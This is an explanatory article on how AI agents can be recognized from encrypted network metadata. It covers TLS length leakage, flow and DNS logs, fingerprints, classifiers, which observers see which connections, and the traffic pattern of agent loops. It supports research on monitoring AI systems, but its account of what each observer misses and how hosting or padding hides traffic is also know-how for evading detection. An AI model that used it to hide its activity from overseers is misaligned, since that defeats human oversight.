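# Recognizing AI agents from encrypted network traffic

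## What does encryption leave visible when an AI agent is at work?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions for tools to carry out and receives the results. The program keeps sending messages over a network to the computer that runs the model, and often to websites, databases and other services. Nearly all of these messages are encrypted, so someone who records them on the way cannot read them, but can still see where each one went, how long it was and when it passed. This kind of information is called metadata, and drawing conclusions from it is called traffic analysis.

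Military listeners in both world wars used traffic analysis, counting and locating radio messages whose ciphers they could not break. With AI agents, the question is whether an internet provider, a cloud company or an intelligence agency could tell that one is running, and perhaps what it is doing, without breaking any encryption.

### An agent and its connections

A chatbot returns text for a person to act on, while in an agent, software acts on the text directly. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved agents on company laptops, defines an agent as a program that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell or a browser. The definition covers a commercial coding assistant as well as a script of a few dozen lines.

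In outline, the program sends the model a task and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or fetching a page. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer.

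All of this happens inside a computer, so an outsider has to infer it from the network connections it creates. The connection from user to agent crosses the network only when the agent runs on a remote server, since someone using an agent on their own laptop types into a local program. The connection from agent to model leads to a model endpoint, the network address at which a language model answers requests. Most agents make this connection, but it isn't needed when the model runs on the same machine. Connections from agent to tools vary the most, because an agent may query a remote database, which produces traffic, or edit a local file, which doesn't.

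A finding about one of these connections may not apply to another. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded traffic between agents and models for *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, while AgentPrint, an earlier system they review, analyzes traffic between users and agents.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. When the project published a new version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Programs called MCP servers provide the tools, and the specification defines two standard ways to communicate with them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). With "stdio", the agent's software starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it locally, so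 a call to the server sends nothing over the network, although the tool itself may then go online. With "Streamable HTTP", each message to the server is an ordinary web request.

Since the July version, each of these web requests is self-contained, with no opening exchange or session. It must also name the tool in a header, so that an organization's own gateway can route the call without parsing the message body. An internet provider cannot read that header because encryption covers the whole request.

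### One request, step by step

Suppose a coding agent on an office laptop is repairing a program and needs the model's next instruction. The connection will use TLS, the standard protocol for encrypting web traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, defines the current version, TLS 1.3, in *RFC 9846* (2026).

Before connecting, the laptop looks up the model endpoint's numerical IP address through a directory service called DNS. Unless someone has set up encrypted lookups, the query travels in plain text and contains the full host name. The laptop then opens a connection to the address and sends a message called the ClientHello, which lists the encryption methods the client supports. The message also contains the server name (SNI), which identifies the requested site, because one machine may host many. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, a March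 2026 standard by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, calls the server name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted and provides a way to encrypt it.

The server replies, and both sides compute shared keys. TLS 1.3 then encrypts the rest of the opening exchange, including the certificate the server uses to prove its identity. After this exchange, the agent sends its request, which TLS encrypts in full. The request has a path (the part of a web address after the host name), headers, a key that identifies the customer, and a body with the prompt. An agent usually also includes the earlier conversation and the results of earlier tool calls in the body.

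A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The full answer might take a long while, so many services stream it, sending small pieces while the model is still generating. According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), services send these pieces either immediately or in batches. In the set-up of Pouryousef and colleagues, the server sent each piece of text as a separate message over a connection that stayed open. An observer of such a stream sees a long run of small encrypted messages, and their lengths can help to reconstruct the words.

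The table lists what an on-path observer can see in this exchange. Such an observer records traffic as it passes, without decrypting or changing it.

| Part of the exchange | Readable on the path? |
|---|---|
| IP addresses and port numbers of both ends | Yes, because routers need the addresses to deliver packets |
| Host name in the DNS lookup | Yes, unless the client encrypts its lookups |
| Server name in the ClientHello | Yes, unless the client encrypts it separately |
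| Server's certificate | No in TLS 1.3, yes in older versions |
| Path, headers and customer key | No |
| Prompt, answer and tool results | No |
| Size, direction and time of each packet | Yes |

An IP address often doesn't identify the service behind it. Many companies use a content-delivery network, a shared set of servers that stands in front of thousands of unrelated sites, and the visible address belongs to that network. Rescorla and colleagues point out that in such settings the server name remains the main explicit sign of the destination. The server name shows which service is being contacted, but not what it is being used for. A connection to a model provider may come from an agent, a person asking for a recipe, or a program that translates product descriptions overnight. Telling these apart requires the information in the last row of the table.

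### Why the length survives encryption

McDonald and Bar Or state the relation on which most of this subject depends:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

The plaintext is the message before encryption, the ciphertext is what travels, and C is a small constant. The standard shows where C comes from. TLS cuts the data into records of at most 16,384 bytes each, and in front of every encrypted record stands a short unencrypted header that gives its length. That length is the sum of four parts:

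length = content + padding + 1 byte for the content type + the cipher's overhead

The common ciphers add a 16-byte tag that exposes tampering, so C, the total added to each record, is 17 bytes if the sender uses no padding. A piece of text that fills 200 bytes produces a record with a stated length of 217, and an observer can subtract 17 to recover the original length. A request of 100,000 bytes needs at least seven records. With seven, the stated lengths add up to 100,119, and subtracting seven times 17 gives the original figure. This figure is the combined length of headers and body, which is close to the length of the prompt but not identical to it. Connections over QUIC, a newer transport for web traffic, lack the record header, but their packet sizes give similar information.

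Knowing a message's length does not break the cipher, because TLS still prevents anyone without the key from reading the message or altering it unnoticed. McDonald and Bar Or likewise note that their attack exploits metadata that TLS inherently reveals rather than a cryptographic weakness. According to an appendix of the IETF standard, TLS is susceptible to analysis of the length and timing of encrypted packets and has no specific defense against it. The attack is easiest, the appendix adds, when an observer has to choose among few possible messages, as with a video service that offers a fixed catalogue.

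The TLS standard lets a sender hide the length of the data in a record by adding any number of zero bytes before encryption. The receiver strips them off, and an outsider cannot tell directly how much of the record was padding. A sender may also transmit records that contain only padding, to cover periods of silence. Padding is optional, however, and the standard does not specify when or how much to pad.

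The reason is that making all messages look alike requires padding each one to the size of the longest, which can greatly increase traffic. If an answer is streamed in 50-byte pieces, padding every piece to a full record would multiply the traffic more than 300 times. In a March 2026 *net/tls_sw* discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, a programmer proposed padding of random length and described padding to the maximum as the stronger policy, but with a much greater loss of performance. Padding also leaves packet timing visible unless the sender delays packets or adds dummy traffic.

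### Flow records and client fingerprints

Few network operators keep every packet. They more often log flows, which takes less storage. A flow is the set of packets that two addresses exchange over one connection. A router or monitoring device summarizes each flow in one record, or one for each direction, in a format such as NetFlow or IPFIX. A record might show that between 10:02:14 and 10:02:51 a laptop sent 96,000 bytes in 190 packets to port 443 of a certain address, and received 60,000 bytes in 240 packets.

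Such a record is small enough to keep for months, but it is a crude summary. The incoming packets in the example average 250 bytes, which is consistent with a streamed answer from a model but also with many other kinds of traffic. The order of the packets and the pauses between them would show an answer arriving piece by piece, but the record omits both unless the device was set to record extra statistics.

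The ClientHello can also help identify the program that sent it, because programs differ in the TLS versions, encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional extensions they offer. An observer can condense these choices into a short code called a TLS client fingerprint. The older method, JA3, computes the code from the TLS version, the cipher suites, the extensions and two lists that concern elliptic-curve cryptography. Its successor, JA4, sorts the cipher suites and extensions first, so a browser that shuffles its extensions on every connection keeps the same code. JA3S and JA4S fingerprint the server's reply.

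These fingerprints identify the software library that opened the connection, and only indirectly the program that uses it. The method has been used most on malware, where its limits are clear. *Beyond JA4+* (Lipcsey-Magyar, Madarász and Pekar, 2026) examined 16,542 flows from 59 malware families and 42 harmless applications, and found that only 64.9% of the malware families had a signature of their own. Agents are likely to be no easier to identify, since a script that runs an agent and one that downloads weather data may well use the same networking library with the same settings, which would make their fingerprints identical. An agent product that ships with an unusual library would be easier to pick out.

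### From labelled traces to a classifier

An observer identifies destinations and fingerprints by comparing a name or a code with a list. Packet sizes and times require statistical analysis, and the method researchers now apply to AI traffic comes from website fingerprinting. A browser fetches a web page's many files in a similar order at every visit, so each page produces a fairly stable pattern of packet sizes and pauses. Researchers showed that this pattern can reveal which page a person visited, even over Tor, a network of relays that hides the destination address.

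The observer begins by producing traffic whose origin is certain. Pouryousef and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of 10 language models, 100 times over, and stored the 60,000 recordings with the name of the model and the type of prompt attached. They write each recording, or trace, as a list

F = {(tᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)}, i = 1, …, n

in which tᵢ is the time of packet i, sᵢ its size and dᵢ its direction. They withheld everything else from the analysis, including the IP addresses.

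Traces differ in length, which many statistical methods handle poorly, so the next step is to turn each trace into a fixed set of numbers, called features. The team computed 176 features and dropped 8 that never varied. Some are totals and averages. Others describe bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in the same direction. The number of bursts, their sizes and the gaps between them preserve some of the traffic's rhythm, which totals lose.

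A classifier then learns which combinations of features go with which label. The study used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. To label unknown traffic, the observer computes the same features and runs the classifier on them. The same traces can train a classifier to recognize either models or prompt types, depending on which are used as labels.

A classifier's test score depends heavily on how researchers divide their data between training and testing. If recordings of one prompt end up in both sets, the classifier can score well by recognizing the prompt. To prevent this, Pouryousef and colleagues trained each classifier in their prompt-type experiments on 48 prompts and tested it on 12 others. They do make the generous assumption that the observer can correctly separate the traffic into individual interactions. This may be hard on a real laptop, where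 mail, updates and several browser tabs share the connection. In website fingerprinting, later studies with actual traffic and changing network conditions showed that laboratory results may not transfer directly to realistic settings, which is some reason for caution here.

### How researchers score a classifier

The benchmark of Pouryousef and colleagues is a closed-world test, which means that every sample belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on ten models will assign any input to one of those ten, even a video call. An open-world test also includes samples of unknown origin, which the classifier has to identify as matching none of its classes. This is much closer to the situation of an internet provider. McDonald and Bar Or moved partway toward an open-world test by setting questions on one sensitive topic against 11,716 unrelated questions, but all of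 their traffic still came from known model services.

The two most important measures for a detector that raises alarms are precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that raise an alarm. A hypothetical detector might examine 1,000 connections, 50 of which come from agents.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other software | 15 | 935 | 950 |

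The detector raised 60 alarms and 45 were right, so its precision is 45/60, or 75%. It found 45 of the 50 agents, so its recall is 45/50, or 90%. A detector can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Lipcsey-Magyar and colleagues calculated that a detector relying on TLS fingerprints alone could reach about 99.6% precision on their malware data but no more than 64.9% recall, because the remaining families had no signature of their own. Some studies combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 82% for the invented detector.

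Most classifiers produce a score for each sample, and the user decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. To avoid depending on one threshold, McDonald and Bar Or report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier reaches 100%, and random guessing gets roughly the share of real cases in the test data.

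Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can mislead badly when one class is rare. In the example it is 98%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still reach 95%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall of every class:

BA = (1/C) × Σ TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FNᵢ)

C is now the number of classes, TPᵢ the number of samples of class i that the classifier labelled correctly, and FNᵢ the number it missed. The invented detector has a recall of 90% for agents and 98.4% for other software, so its balanced accuracy is 94.2%. The silent detector gets 50%, the same as a coin toss. With ten classes, guessing yields 10%.

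Balanced accuracy can mislead too, because it doesn't reflect the base rate, which is how common agents are in the traffic being searched. In the example the base rate is 5%. If it were far lower and the detector's error rates stayed the same, recall and balanced accuracy would not change, but precision would fall sharply, because other software would trigger about as many false alarms while there would be far fewer agents to detect.

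## Who can see which part of an agent's traffic?

An agent connects to its user, its model and its tools, and few outsiders can see all three connections. The ones an observer sees depend mainly on where the agent runs, and four placements cover most cases.

When a coding assistant runs on a laptop, only its calls to the remote model and remote tools cross the network. If the owner moves the same program to a rented cloud machine, those calls leave from a data center, and the owner's network carries only the session in which they give instructions and read results. Some model providers also run complete agents on their own servers, alongside the model. An agent that runs on private hardware with its own model contacts no model provider and produces outside traffic only when it uses a remote tool.

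Moving an agent from a laptop to a model provider's servers can hide the sites it visits from the user's internet provider. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) found that agents that answer questions by searching and reading the web contact 70 to 140 domains per query when they run locally. The user's internet provider carries all of those visits. If the model provider hosts the agent, the visits start from the model provider's servers instead. The user's internet provider may then carry only one encrypted connection, to the same company the user would contact to chat with the model. Coding agents can also run remotely. Canale and Soulis left GitHub's cloud coding agent out of their study of company laptops because such agents leave no footprint on the laptop.

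In the table, "user", "model" and "tools" stand for the three connections. The table applies when nobody uses a VPN or another relay, which would change where the traffic can be observed, and when private hardware is on the user's premises.

| Observer | Laptop, remote model | Rented cloud machine, remote model | Hosted by the model provider | Private hardware, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local network or employer | Model, tools | User | User | Tools |
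| User's internet provider | Model, tools | User | User | Tools |
| DNS resolver (names only) | Model, tools | User at the user's resolver; model, tools at the cloud's | User at the user's resolver; tools at the provider's | Tools |
| Content-delivery network (only sites it serves) | Model, tools | Model, tools | User, tools | Tools |
| Cloud operator | Only services it hosts | User, model, tools | Whatever crosses its network, if the provider rents from it | Only tools it hosts |
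| Model provider | Model, in plaintext | Model, in plaintext | All three, in plaintext | None |
| Signals-intelligence agency (only links it taps) | Model, tools | User, model, tools | User, tools | Tools |

### Employers and internet providers

Microsoft's announcement of Whisper Leak, the attack that McDonald and Bar Or developed, gave three examples of possible attackers: someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router, someone on the local network, and a state actor at the internet provider. All of them can record full packets, with exact sizes and times. The operator of a company network can usually tell its laptops apart, but an internet provider often sees one public address for a whole office or household because the router shares it among all the devices.

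Canale and Soulis point out that an employer monitoring its network can't see which program on a laptop opened a connection, what a laptop does on other networks, or whether it is running a model locally. Software on the laptop can fill some of these gaps. Their detector uses Windows' list of recent DNS lookups to link a program to the name of the service it contacted. When the service is behind a shared content-delivery network, this works only until the lookup expires, after one to five minutes. Some employers also install their own certificate on company laptops so that a proxy can decrypt and inspect the traffic. These employers have little need of traffic analysis because they can read the prompts directly.

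Internet providers usually keep a summary of a customer's traffic. The UK government's *Communications data code of practice* describes one kind, the internet connection record, which identifies the service a customer connected to but includes none of the content. The record is likely to include a reference to the customer's account, the addresses and port numbers of both ends, and the start and end times. It may also include the volume of data in each direction and the name of the service. Connections that a device makes automatically can count too, so an agent's calls could appear under its owner's account, mixed with the rest of the household's online activity. The authorities can compel a company to keep these records for a year if a judicial commissioner approves the order, according to Civil Service World's *Wall of silence surrounds plan for nationwide collection of citizens’ internet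 records*.

An internet connection record is mostly useful for identifying which company to ask about a connection. The code of practice gives the example of a social networking app that stays connected all the time. The record leads investigators to the company, where they can make further inquiries. A record of a connection to a model provider could serve the same purpose. But the record has no packet sizes, so nobody could later run a classifier like that of Pouryousef and colleagues on it. Anyone who wants to use packet sizes has to record them while the traffic is passing.

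### DNS resolvers and content-delivery networks

A DNS resolver is the server that finds the IP address for a host name. Its operator can see the name, the time of the request and the address it came from, but not the agent's messages or their size. The resolver may belong to the internet provider, the employer, a cloud company or an independent service, and its operator decides how long to keep the logs.

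Each entry in the resolver logs of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, contains the name looked up, the time, the answer, the address that sent the query, and identifiers for the customer's account and the machine, according to AWS's *Values that appear in VPC Resolver query logs*. A lookup of a model endpoint's name is good evidence that some program on that machine was about to contact the model, but poor evidence of how often it did so. Resolvers store each answer for a set period, and the logs omit queries answered from this store, as AWS's *Resolver query logging* explains. If an answer stays valid for five minutes, an agent that works for an hour produces at most about 12 entries, whether it calls the model 20 times or 2,000. It may produce fewer if another machine on the same private network has just looked up the same name.

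A company that runs a content-delivery network sees far more than an internet provider does, because it normally has to decrypt a request before answering it from a stored copy or passing it to the right server. If it decrypts traffic in front of a model endpoint, it handles prompts and answers in plaintext, as the model provider does. However, it sees only its own customers' sites among the hundred or so domains that a research agent visits. How long it keeps its logs depends largely on its contracts with those customers.

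### Cloud operators

When an agent runs on a rented machine, all three connections cross the cloud operator's network. The operator could technically copy full packets, but it ordinarily produces flow logs, which AWS and Google offer to customers for monitoring their own machines.

According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record summarizes one flow over an interval of up to ten minutes by default, or up to one minute if the customer chooses. On machines built on AWS's newer Nitro hardware, the interval is never longer than a minute. Each record includes the customer's account number along with the usual addresses, totals and times. If an agent keeps one connection to a model open for ten minutes and makes 20 calls over it, a ten-minute record merges all 20 into a single total for each direction. One-minute records would show which minutes were busy, but neither kind contains the size of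 any single packet. AWS also skips records when the logging system exceeds its internal capacity, and one skipped record may represent several flows.

Google's logs are coarser in another way, since they rest on a sample of the packets. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, describe two stages. The physical host first samples the packets, taking all of them when it is quiet but perhaps only one in 1,000 when traffic is very heavy. The customer can then discard a share of the resulting logs to save money. The system scales the counts back up to estimate the true total, with a margin of error, at 95% confidence, of roughly

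error (%) ≈ 196 / √c

where c is the number of packets in the sample. The effect on an agent's traffic is easy to work out. Take the exchange described earlier, in which a laptop sent 190 packets and received 240, and suppose that it came from a cloud machine instead. A host that samples one packet in ten would catch about 43 of the 430, for a margin of about 30% either way. At one in 1,000, there is about a 65% chance that the sample contains none of them and the exchange leaves no trace.

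Byte counts are less certain still when packets differ in size, because the margin becomes

error (%) ≈ 196 × √((CV² + 1) / c)

in which CV is the standard deviation of packet size divided by the mean. An agent's traffic tends to mix full packets that carry long prompts with small ones that carry pieces of a streamed answer. With a CV of 1, the 30% margin in the example would grow to 42%.

Large totals are much more reliable. For a million packets, Sachs and Raz report that the packet count is 99% accurate on a typical host and 95% accurate on one with an exceptionally low sampling rate. Sampled logs can therefore show that a machine exchanges a lot of data with a certain address over a month, but they may reveal little about a single model call. According to *VPC Flow Logs*, Google Cloud stores the logs for 30 days by default, and the customer can extend this period.

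When a flow log gives only the address of a shared content-delivery network, the operator can often identify the service from its DNS logs. If a machine looked up a model endpoint's name, received an address, and connected to that address a second later, the connection almost certainly went to the model. This works only if the machine uses the cloud's own resolver.

AWS already analyzes flow logs and DNS logs together for customers who buy GuardDuty, its threat-detection service. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* says that the service uses its own duplicate stream of these logs, even if the customer has never created any. GuardDuty extracts various fields to look for known malicious addresses and unusual behavior, then discards the logs. So AWS can produce this data without any logging by the customer, but whether it searches the traffic of customers without GuardDuty, or looks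 for AI agents in particular, is conjecture.

A cloud operator also has records that don't come from the network. AWS logs the commands customers give its management systems, such as those to set up a network or change a user's permissions, along with who sent each command, when, and from what address. Bills show what the customer rented, including whether a machine has the graphics processors that large models usually need. Unlike flow data alone, these records may link a machine to a named customer, but they don't show that an agent is running on it.

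Account records are sometimes more informative than network records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to language models through Bedrock. Its flow logs can label a destination with the AWS service it belongs to, but they have no label for Bedrock, so a call to a model would presumably carry a general label that covers much other traffic. The bill for the same call has to show what the customer bought. Customers can also add the names of their own software services to flow logs. A name like "research-agent" would be an obvious clue, but it comes from the customer's settings rather than from traffic analysis.

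### Why the model provider needs no traffic analysis

The model provider decrypts the traffic at its end of the connection, so it can read every request. The messages contain the tool calls and their results, so the provider doesn't have to infer the agent's loop from sizes and pauses. The customer key in each request also links that request to an account. How long the provider keeps this data depends on its policy and the customer's contract.

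A model provider doesn't directly observe what an agent on someone else's machine does with its tools. If the agent downloads a large file and sends the model a one-line summary, the provider learns of the download only from the tool call and the summary. If the agent divides its work between two providers, each sees only part of the conversation.

Another company may sit between the agent and the company running the model. The routes to a model listed by Canale and Soulis include aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resell hundreds of models through one service, and hosted gateways such as Cloudflare's. An aggregator has the customer's account and handles the plaintext, while the company running the model may know only that the request came from the aggregator. An outside investigator with legal powers then needs to know which company to ask, and traffic records can help to identify it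 even if they reveal nothing else about the agent.

### How intelligence agencies collect and search metadata

An agency that taps a major cable may see traffic from many of the networks described so far, but only the traffic that crosses the cable. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a report from the US National Academies, describes three steps. The agency first extracts messages or call records from the signal. A filter then compares each item with a "discriminant", a precise description of what to keep, such as all telephone calls from France to Yemen. Finally, the agency stores the selected items in a database until they reach the legal retention limit, and discards the rest, usually within minutes or hours.

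A cable between two routers carries many people's packets mixed together, so a machine has to examine everything that passes to find the few items wanted. The committee's report counts data as collected only once the agency stores it. It acknowledges another view, that the agency violates privacy as soon as it captures the signal.

A discriminant, the criterion for selecting which traffic to keep, can be as simple as an address or a set of addresses. Collection is targeted if the discriminant selects one suspect's email, and bulk if much of what it selects concerns people of no interest. The National Research Council found no precise threshold between the two, but a filter that kept all connections to a popular model provider would certainly be bulk collection.

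Analysts often search the stored data by contact chaining. They start from a "seed", such as a suspect's telephone number, and list everyone who has communicated with it (one hop), then everyone who has communicated with those people (two hops). In one of the National Research Council's examples, an analyst lists the calls of two people linked to a Somali pirate network and finds three unknown numbers that appear in both lists. One of the three also appears in the calls of other known pirates, and may connect two groups. The method needs only the identifiers at both ends of each communication, which can be telephone numbers, email addresses or IP addresses. Analysts discard many of the contacts they find, such as a car mechanic or an IT help desk.

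A related technique finds a suspect who has changed numbers. The analyst looks among the two-hop contacts for an identifier that communicates with many of the same people as the old one did. This requires bulk data, since the new identifier wasn't a known target when the agency collected the data. More generally, the National Research Council concluded that no software can fully replace bulk collection for answering questions about the past once a new target becomes known. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US government watchdog, had judged that bulk telephone metadata was not valuable enough to justify the loss of privacy. The Council's committee called this a policy judgment that didn't conflict with its own technical conclusion.

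Unlike contact chaining, which begins with someone already under suspicion, a search for undeclared agents would begin with a pattern. The closest official parallel is a British proposal for using internet connection records, which the lawyer David Anderson examined in the *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023). Until then, British authorities could use the records to identify an unknown person only if they already knew which service the person had used and when, for example from the logs of a seized server. They could not search for everyone who had contacted a suspicious combination of services.

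GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, gave Anderson a hypothetical example of such a search, which would look for devices connected to real banking applications and criminals' control servers at the same time, a possible sign of fraud in progress. Anderson's team discussed the case with the agency at a classified level and found it realistic. Graham Smith, a respondent to the consultation, objected that Parliament had set strict limits on purpose, and that usefulness to investigators was not in itself a reason to relax them. Anderson nevertheless recommended the new power, at first only for the intelligence services. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* then added further conditions under which authorities may obtain the records.

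### What agencies could do with AI traffic

These documents show how agencies handle telephone, email and web metadata. The National Research Council wrote before language-model agents existed, and Anderson's published examples concern fraud and child sexual abuse. How well the same methods would work on AI agents is conjecture.

Contact chaining would probably fail at a popular model endpoint for the same reason it fails at an IT help desk. If ten million customers contact the endpoint, each is two hops from all the others, so the link is uninformative. Chaining could work much better with rare destinations. If only six machines contact a certain private tool server, a chain starting from one leads to the other five. An operator who moved an agent to a new cloud machine every day might also be traceable if the agent kept using the same few private servers.

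A search by combination of services, like GCHQ's, might look for accounts that contact a model endpoint and then dozens of unrelated sites within a few minutes. Connection records with accurate times could be used for this search, so they could interest anyone trying to verify an international agreement on AI. The search would miss agents that run on a model provider's servers, because their owners' records show only connections to the provider.

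Inference from packet sizes would need more than stored connection records. The National Research Council describes two arrangements that might suit it. In cascaded filtering, a test that needs little computation runs on all the traffic, and a more demanding one runs only on what passes, so an agency could first select traffic by address and then apply a classifier. In bulk analysis, an algorithm processes all the data as it arrives, and the agency keeps the results and deletes the rest. An agency could thus keep a list of suspected AI agents without storing any packets. The Council's committee regarded such a scheme as a variant of bulk collection if a significant portion of the results concerned people who were not targets, and most people who run an agent would not be targets.

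## What does an agent's loop of model calls and tool calls look like on the network?

An agent's loop leaves a repeating pattern on its connection to the model. The agent sends a burst of data and receives a slower stream back, the connection goes quiet while a tool runs, and then the agent sends a somewhat larger burst. An observer could predict most of this from how the loop works, without recording an agent. Measurements of real agents broadly support the pattern, but they give only mixed support to the common claim that agents send more data than they receive.

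### One turn of the loop

A turn, in what follows, is one call to the model plus any tools that run as a result. The agent resends the whole conversation each time because language-model services often keep no memory between calls. Ding, Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents*, write the length of request number N as

L_N = S_N + H_N + p_N

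S_N is the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The newest input, p_N, is either a message from the user or the result of a tool call. H_N is the history, the sum of all earlier inputs and answers:

H_N = Σ (pᵢ + oᵢ), i = 1, …, N − 1

where oᵢ is the model's answer in turn i. If the system prompt stays the same, each request exceeds the previous one by exactly the last answer plus the new tool result. An on-path observer can subtract one request's size from the next and estimate how much the agent has just added to the conversation.

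Once the request has arrived, the model processes it and begins to answer. Cisco's *AI Impact on Wide Area Networks* (2026) gives the usual formula for how long this takes:

latency = time to first token + time per output token × number of output tokens

An observer sees almost nothing during the first part of a model call, but if the service streams its answers, small packets arrive at a fairly steady pace during the second. The report cites about 9 milliseconds per token for GPT-5.2 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.5, both since replaced by newer models. It estimates the network delay at about 20 to 50 milliseconds and the model's work at about 5 seconds, so the timing of the traffic depends mainly on the model.

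Models that reason before they answer lengthen the pause between a request and the start of the response. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) analyzes tests made for 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards. In tests on self-hosted models, the first token arrived after 0.35 seconds in an ordinary streamed chat and after 6.45 seconds in a reasoning chat.

The connection to the model is then idle while any tool runs. A tool that fetches a web page may produce a DNS lookup, a new connection to another address, and a download. The agent sends its next request to the model once the result is ready. An observer who sees only the model connection can measure the idle time, which is roughly how long the tool took. If the tool's connection is also visible, the observer can watch activity move from one connection to the other.

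### An example of 20 turns

Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, most of it instructions, tool descriptions and a few files. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens, of which 300 are the model's answer and 1,700 the tool's result. A token of English text or code takes up about 4 bytes. The model needs 1 second to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each of the 300 tokens, and each tool runs for 3 seconds. One turn then lasts

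1 + 0.02 × 300 + 3 = 10 seconds

and the requests grow as follows.

| Turn | Request leaves at | Context sent | Request size | Total sent so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 10,000 tokens | 40 kB | 40 kB |
| 5 | 40 s | 18,000 tokens | 72 kB | 280 kB |
| 10 | 90 s | 28,000 tokens | 112 kB | 760 kB |
| 15 | 140 s | 38,000 tokens | 152 kB | 1.44 MB |
| 20 | 190 s | 48,000 tokens | 192 kB | 2.32 MB |

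The final context would fit into 192 kB, but the agent sends twelve times that amount because it repeats the early material in every request. For N turns, a starting context of c tokens and growth of g tokens per turn, the total in bytes is

4 × (N × c + g × N(N − 1)/2)

The second term grows with the square of N. Doubling the example to 40 turns more than triples the total, from 2.32 to 7.84 MB. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same quadratic growth in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that each new prompt includes the messages and tool calls from earlier turns.

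The summaries that network operators keep would still show some of this growth. A flow log with one-minute records would combine six turns into each record, and the upstream totals for the first three minutes would be 360, 648 and 936 kB. An observer with only these records could not count the turns, but could see upstream traffic rising steadily.

### How closely real agents follow this model

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the best check on the example, with logs of actual work. It collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, with about 357,000 model calls. In the more than 96% of turns where the context grew, it grew by an average of 1,719 tokens with Claude Code and 1,838 with Codex. The median answer had 214 tokens. The context growth and answer length are both close to those in the example.

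The example's starting size is less realistic. A typical request in these logs had about 120,000 tokens of context, which would be 480 kB at 4 bytes per token, two and a half times the size of the example's largest request. Twenty turns is also longer than usual. The median user instruction needed only one further turn after the first, although about a tenth needed 20 or more.

Timing varies far more than size. Zhu and colleagues found that tools took 0.1 seconds in the median turn but 16.8 seconds on average, because a few calls run for minutes or hours. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of the time spent on them. The model took a median of 4.9 seconds per turn and a mean of 11.5. A trace is therefore likely to show runs of requests a few seconds apart, with an occasional long gap while a test suite or another program finishes.

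Waiting for the user causes even longer gaps. After an agent finished, the median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of the waits exceeded 20 minutes. Over whole sessions, these waits took up 92% of the time. The developers used the agents mainly for research and for building computer systems. An agent that answers customers' emails all night would have a different schedule.

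Ding and colleagues studied agents that reach their tools through MCP. They modified Cline, an open-source coding assistant, to log every exchange with the model, and completed 820 tasks with nine models. The tasks ranged from asking for the current time to finding the cheapest hazelnut coffee on the web. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average request had 27,268 tokens and the average answer 271. The team's totals imply about six requests and about 71 seconds per task for this model, or one request every 12 seconds.

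The team compared this imbalance with 90 days of general traffic through OpenRouter, the aggregator described earlier. The ratio of answer tokens to prompt tokens was 2 to 30 times lower in the MCP tasks. In public collections of chatbot conversations, answers are 1.5 to 6.3 times as long as prompts. The experiments ended in May 2025 and counted tokens rather than packets, but the cause the team identified still applies wherever an agent resends its context.

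In this work, the prompt also grew roughly in proportion to the number of tools the user had enabled, so the size of an agent's first request partly reflects its configuration. The simple tasks used almost the same number of tokens on every run, while web-browsing tasks varied widely, so an observer would have a better chance of recognizing a routine job than an open-ended one.

A long series of requests can come from repeated failures rather than a large task. Ding and colleagues saw failed tool calls set off loops in which the prompt grew rapidly but the agent made no progress. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the number of turns varied greatly with task and model, and traced one very high count to retries after failures.

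### Does an agent send more than it receives?

Counting only text, the agent in the worked example sends far more than it receives. The model's twenty answers of 300 tokens each total about 24 kB, and the requests contain nearly 100 times as much. This is the usual reason for expecting agents to stand out among web traffic, most of which flows from server to user.

Streaming makes answers much larger on the network, because the service wraps each piece in a structured message with identifiers and other metadata. In the tests that Bouazizi analyzes, requests took up 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token, close to plain text, but streamed answers took up 398 to 440 bytes per output token. At these rates, the agent in the example would send 2.6 to 3.1 MB and receive 2.4 to 2.6 MB, nearly equal amounts, even though it sends far more tokens than it receives.

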